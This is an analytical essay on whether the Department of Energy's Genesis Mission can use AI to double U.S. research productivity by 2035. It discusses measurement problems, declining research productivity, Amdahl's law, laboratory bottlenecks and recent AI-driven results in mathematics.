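The Department of Energy's anniversary fact sheet repeats the goal and lists numbers of projects, institutions and dollars, which are inputs to research. The yearly report to the president must cover scientific results, but the executive order, as printed in the Federal Register, gives no starting figure to compare them with.

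Outside experts noticed the gap early. Girishankar and Borges listed how to "rigorously define and track research output" as an unresolved question in *The Genesis Mission: Can the United States' Bet on AI Revitalize U.S. Science?*, their analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. IFP asked the DOE to narrow its list of 26 challenges and set a numerical target for each, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had one goal. The list has since grown.

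When Power Magazine asked Gil how he would know the mission had succeeded, he said it should produce 50 to 100 breakthroughs comparable to AlphaFold within three to five years. That target is specific but very demanding. The mission has 297 projects, so between one in six and one in three would have to match AlphaFold, which earned its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. That would mean 10 to 33 such breakthroughs a year, far more than the three annual science Nobel Prizes could reward. Gil either expects something extraordinary or has a lower standard in mind.

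The DOE could still choose a measure. It can count 2025's papers or patents later from existing databases, but it can't recover how long a typical experiment took, or how many ideas a team tested per dollar, unless somebody kept records. A sensible approach would be to pick a few hundred ordinary research tasks now, record what they cost and how long they take, and measure them again every year.

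### How each measure can mislead

The table lists the most obvious candidates and some ways that each could double without any improvement in science.

| Measure | How it could double anyway |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist | Scientists split results into smaller papers or have AI write more of them |
| Citations | A crowded field produces more papers, which cite one another |
| Patents | Companies patent small changes or file patents to block rivals |
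| Time to a result | Teams choose easier problems or time only the step that AI speeds up |
| Economic growth per researcher | The economy grows for other reasons |
| Number of breakthroughs | Officials lower the bar for what counts as one |

The universities and philanthropies at the February 2026 summit spent four sessions on this problem. According to the Department of Energy, they strongly agreed that counts of papers and citations are poor proxies for productivity. They wanted to measure impact instead, using measures such as validated models, technologies that reach practical use, or progress on the challenges. Some asked for deliberately "fuzzy" metrics, which would be harder to game but would also make it harder to show that the department had missed its goal.

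Participants estimated that a discovery usually takes about 20 years to affect the world. At that pace, a discovery made today would have its effect around 2046, eleven years after the deadline. The DOE will have to judge most of the decade's research before anyone knows its impact, so it will need some early indicator, even an imperfect one.

Duraisamy described a worry among participants that the mission might double output while "accidentally destroying the conditions that produce the 1% of work that actually matters". If most of the value of research comes from a few unusual results, rewarding volume could leave the country worse off, because the scientists capable of those results would spend more time reading and reviewing everyone else's papers.

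Any measure of productivity also has to include the cost of the AI. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year and uses another $50,000 worth of computing, her output has to rise by more than 20% for the laboratory to get more for its money. Companies are donating much of the mission's computing for now, so the mission's budget understates what the research costs.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

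Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, and meeting the laboratories' five-year deadline requires 14.9%. Both figures assume that productivity would otherwise stay level, but the best-known study of the subject found that it has been falling for decades.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, started from a simple equation:

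growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If chips, crops or the whole economy improve by a steady percentage each year while the number of researchers rises, each researcher must be contributing less. The economists counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker, which puts spending on equipment and salaries into the same unit.

Their clearest example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a pattern known as Moore's law. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed. That implies research productivity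 fell about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years.

If this trend continued, research productivity in 2035 would be about 59% of today's level. For it to be double today's level instead, AI would have to make research 3.4 times as productive as it would otherwise be, an improvement of about 13% a year.

One good objection to the method is that Bloom and colleagues count ideas in percentages. A breeder who raises the yield of corn from 50 bushels an acre to 55 has made a 10% gain. A breeder who starts at 150 bushels must add 15 to make the same percentage gain, and a critic could fairly say that the second breeder achieved three times as much. Philippon (2022) argued in *Additive Growth* that the productivity of whole economies has grown by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. If so, we should expect the growth rate to fall even when researchers are as good as ever.

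Another objection is that economic growth depends on much more than research, including education, regulation and competition. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2025), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms for 46 years and looked separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They found that patents per researcher had risen, that the link between patents and growth was fairly stable, and that the slowdown in growth came mostly from changes unrelated to patenting. Whether research productivity is rising or falling can therefore depend on the measure used, so the lack of an official one is a serious problem.

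Bloom and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by studying individual products and diseases as well as the economy. Progress in chips doesn't depend on regulation or schooling the way national growth does. I find the chip example hard to dismiss, although chips may be unusual because the industry has been approaching physical limits.

What AI can do about a fall in productivity depends on why productivity would fall. Girishankar and Borges give the common explanation that scientists found the easy things first. Galileo could study gravity with household objects, but physicists now need detectors that cost a billion dollars. AI might help by searching through more difficult possibilities. Girishankar and Borges also mention theories that researchers have become less able and that boundaries between disciplines keep them on narrow problems, but a faster computer wouldn't do much about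 either.

### The steps that don't speed up

Even very fast AI has a limited effect if it speeds up only part of a project. Suppose a share f of the project's time becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes half of the work ten times faster, f is 0.5 and s is 10. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is only 1.8 times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of adding processors to a computer.

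If AI helps with only half of the work (f = 0.5), no value of s is large enough to double the speed. Even a surrogate model that is 10,000 times faster falls slightly short. Doubling the speed requires s to equal f ÷ (f − 0.5). If AI helps with 55% of the work, it has to make that work 11 times faster. At 75%, three times faster is enough, and at 90%, 2.25 times is enough. The doubling goal therefore depends much more on how widely AI helps than on how much it speeds up any one step. A tool that made data cleaning, purchasing, paperwork and writing three times faster might contribute more than another famous model.

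The formula treats the slow steps as fixed, but AI can also reduce how many of them a team needs. If a better prediction lets the team in the example skip half of its experiments, the other half of the project shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. The total falls to 0.30, making the project 3.3 times faster. The formula also measures only time, and a delay may hurt a researcher's schedule more than her productivity. A chemist who waits three weeks for a part can work on something else.

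### Gottscho's slowest loop

Richard Gottscho, a former chief technology officer of the chip equipment maker Lam Research, made a similar point at the Nano Summit. According to DiCristofaro's article, he said the "slowest learning loop" was between new materials and working devices. AI can propose a material in seconds, and a laboratory can often make a small sample fairly quickly. But a chip contains many layers of different materials, and a promising film may react with the layer below it or fail when the factory heats the wafer in a later step. Engineers discover these problems by building the device, which can take weeks or months.

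Livia Racz, another speaker, proposed an AI-enabled mini-fab, a small chip factory for research. Commercial fabs are so expensive that their owners are reluctant to interrupt production or risk contamination to try an unfamiliar material. Researchers could take more of those risks in a mini-fab.

A mini-fab might speed up research more than better predictions would. Suppose one round of learning takes a week of simulation, two weeks of making and measuring a film, and 12 weeks of building and testing a device. A perfect surrogate that replaced the simulation would cut the round from 15 weeks to 14, making it about 7% faster. A mini-fab that cut building and testing the device to three weeks would shorten the round to six weeks, making it 2.5 times as fast. With both, the round would take five weeks and be three times as fast.

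The AI would presumably help schedule the machines, adjust their settings and spot faults early. Racz's idea leaves open whether a result from a small line would carry over to a large factory with different machines. If engineers had to repeat most of the work there, the slowest loop would just move to a later stage. Still, I think Gottscho and Racz were closer to the central problem than most public discussion of the mission, which is largely about models and supercomputers.

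### How much time does AI save scientists now?

The most useful recent survey, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026), comes from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. It covered 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and they reported that it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week.

A researcher who works 45 hours a week and saves seven can do the same work in 38. If she uses the saved hours equally well, her output rises by about 18%, which is roughly two and a half years of progress at the 7.2% a year needed to double in ten years.

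But these are the scientists' own estimates, and people can be bad at making them. In METR's 2025 experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools, but the gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to be cautious about the seven hours. Google also sells AI tools, though the survey's least flattering finding suggests the researchers weren't trying to advertise them.

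About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues concluded that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

A laboratory that used to think of 12 ideas a year and test ten might, with AI, think of 24 and test 12. It would then test only 20% more ideas, and its backlog would grow by 12 a year instead of two. The extra ideas would still help by letting the laboratory choose the most promising 12 from a longer list. How much they help would depend on how well people can recognize a good idea before testing it.

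People who build the tools see the same difficulty. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls how to validate AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. It also raises concerns about keeping peer review functioning.

Aiken (2026) cites a global survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools in 2025, up from 37% a year earlier, but only 22% of the American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. Aiken argues that careers in science reward speed and volume, so researchers have a reason to adopt the tools anyway.

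### More papers on fewer topics

In a much larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to use titles and abstracts to identify papers that used AI, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

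Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. They also became research project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Their teams were smaller, averaging 5.6 people instead of 6.9, mostly because they had fewer junior scientists.

Hao and colleagues measured the range of topics by using another model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured how wide an area different samples of papers covered. Samples of AI papers covered 4.63% less than samples of other papers. The scientists who built on an AI paper also engaged with one another 22% less. The pattern held in more than 70% of over 200 subfields, and the best explanation seemed to be that AI research concentrates where there is plenty of data.

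The doubling goal would be easy to meet, at least in number of papers, if AI caused the whole difference in output, but I doubt that it does. In that case, if half of a group of scientists who don't use AI started using it and tripled their output, the group's average number of papers per scientist would double. But ambitious scientists with good funding are probably more likely to adopt a new tool, and they would have published more even without it. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage remained when they compared people with similar early careers, which removes some of this problem but not all.

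The narrowing is modest, at 4.63%, and smaller than the headline about it suggests. The figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI papers used older methods, such as programs that classify images, and the results for language models are preliminary. A modern AI agent can read across fields, which those programs couldn't, so it might widen the range of topics, but it might also lead thousands of scientists to pursue the same suggestion.

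The link to data is the most important part for the Genesis Mission. Because the mission relies on the DOE's archives, it will tend to favour questions those archives can answer. Duraisamy reports a related complaint from the summit that the challenges' milestones and timelines suit completing known tasks, whereas discovery needs long horizons and a tolerance for failure.

### Why mathematics is different

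Mathematics sped up in 2026 in a way that no other science has. The post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had four. In November, a proof found with AI resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all.

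In September, about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

Mathematics has almost no slow physical step. An AI agent can try an argument, find the error and try again thousands of times in a day. If the proof is written in a proof-checking language such as Lean, a computer can then confirm that every line follows from the ones before it. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended problem, but that is usually much less work than checking the proof. In the formula, f is close to 1, so a large s gives a large gain.

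AI can do much of the translation into such a language. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of agents turned a human proof of about 15,000 pages into a computer-checked version in 24 days. They also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Even here, though, people have to understand the results, and that has become a slow step. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received 1,665 submissions for 2027, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous years. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its programme committee wrote that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions and asks for a video of an author explaining the work. Mathematics has already far more than doubled its productivity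 if the measure is theorems proved, but the gain in what mathematicians understand and can use is smaller, and nobody has measured it.

Code, chip designs and parts of theoretical physics also allow quick checks by computer. But the Navier–Stokes result is about what a set of equations allows, while an engineer designing a turbine blade still has to test one in a hot gas stream to see whether it cracks.

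### The case that it could happen

The best argument for the goal is that it requires only a moderate improvement across most of research, and that AI could provide this over ten years. Scientists already report a gain of almost a fifth from tools that barely existed a few years ago. The tools are improving quickly, and a tool that can prove famous theorems will presumably get better at planning experiments and finding faults in them.

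AI can also speed up the slow steps themselves. Girishankar and Borges mention a robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days, more than a typical doctoral student would run in four years. Better predictions can make some experiments unnecessary, and administrative delays can be cut too. Participants at the February summit said that it can take one to two years to secure funding. The DOE took about four months from opening its March call to choosing most of the winners. If a three-year project normally waits 18 months for money, cutting the wait to four months reduces the total time from 54 months to 40, a 35% gain in speed even without AI in the laboratory.

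The mission also doesn't have to reach its goal to be worth the money. A 1% improvement in research that costs a trillion dollars a year is worth about $10 billion annually, more than the budget of the offices under Gil. If the mission caused even a tenth of that improvement, it would pay for its awards so far within a year. This seems to me the strongest reason to support it, so the slogan about doubling seems unnecessary.

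### The case that it won't

Much of what delays research has little to do with thinking or calculating. The Good Science Project's *Moonshots, the Impact of Science Cuts, the Genesis Mission, and more*, a newsletter on science policy, gives two examples from DOE laboratories. A major experiment at Fermilab is a decade behind schedule because a supplier failed to deliver a magnet. NSTX-U, a fusion machine in Princeton, broke down in 2016 when a magnetic coil failed, and it hasn't run since. The DOE still requests around $50 million a year for it.

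A surrogate model might have helped someone predict the failure, but it can't wind a coil. Insiders told the newsletter that the long delay came from installing a magnet, a problem with insulation and a cautious safety culture. Some of the newsletter's other criticism is anonymous and harder to assess. One former laboratory employee described physicists who do nothing but paperwork. If that is common, the DOE could raise productivity without a supercomputer by cutting the paperwork.

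Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity is falling by 5% a year as research gets harder. Even if the decline is only half that fast, the first few years of improvement from AI may do no more than cancel it. For productivity to double by 2035 despite a 2.5% annual decline, AI would have to make research about 2.6 times as productive as it would otherwise be.

Incentives may lead scientists to waste some of the gain. A scientist who saves seven hours can spend them on a better experiment or on another paper, and promotion committees mostly reward the paper, which also gives her colleagues more to read. Funders could change these incentives by paying for replication and for careful reports of failed experiments, which participants at the summit wanted to see.

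Funding is also uncertain. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission is a "decade-long endeavor", so it has to survive at least two presidential elections and ten annual budgets.

I expect fields that do most of their work on computers to more than double their output by 2035, and fields that depend on large machines, living patients or new factories to gain much less. The whole trillion-dollar research effort seems unlikely to double in economic value in that time. Even if it did, much of the gain would not be visible by 2035, because discoveries usually take time to produce economic benefits.

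The laboratories have even less time. If their productivity didn't change in the mission's first year, it now has to rise by 19% a year for four years.
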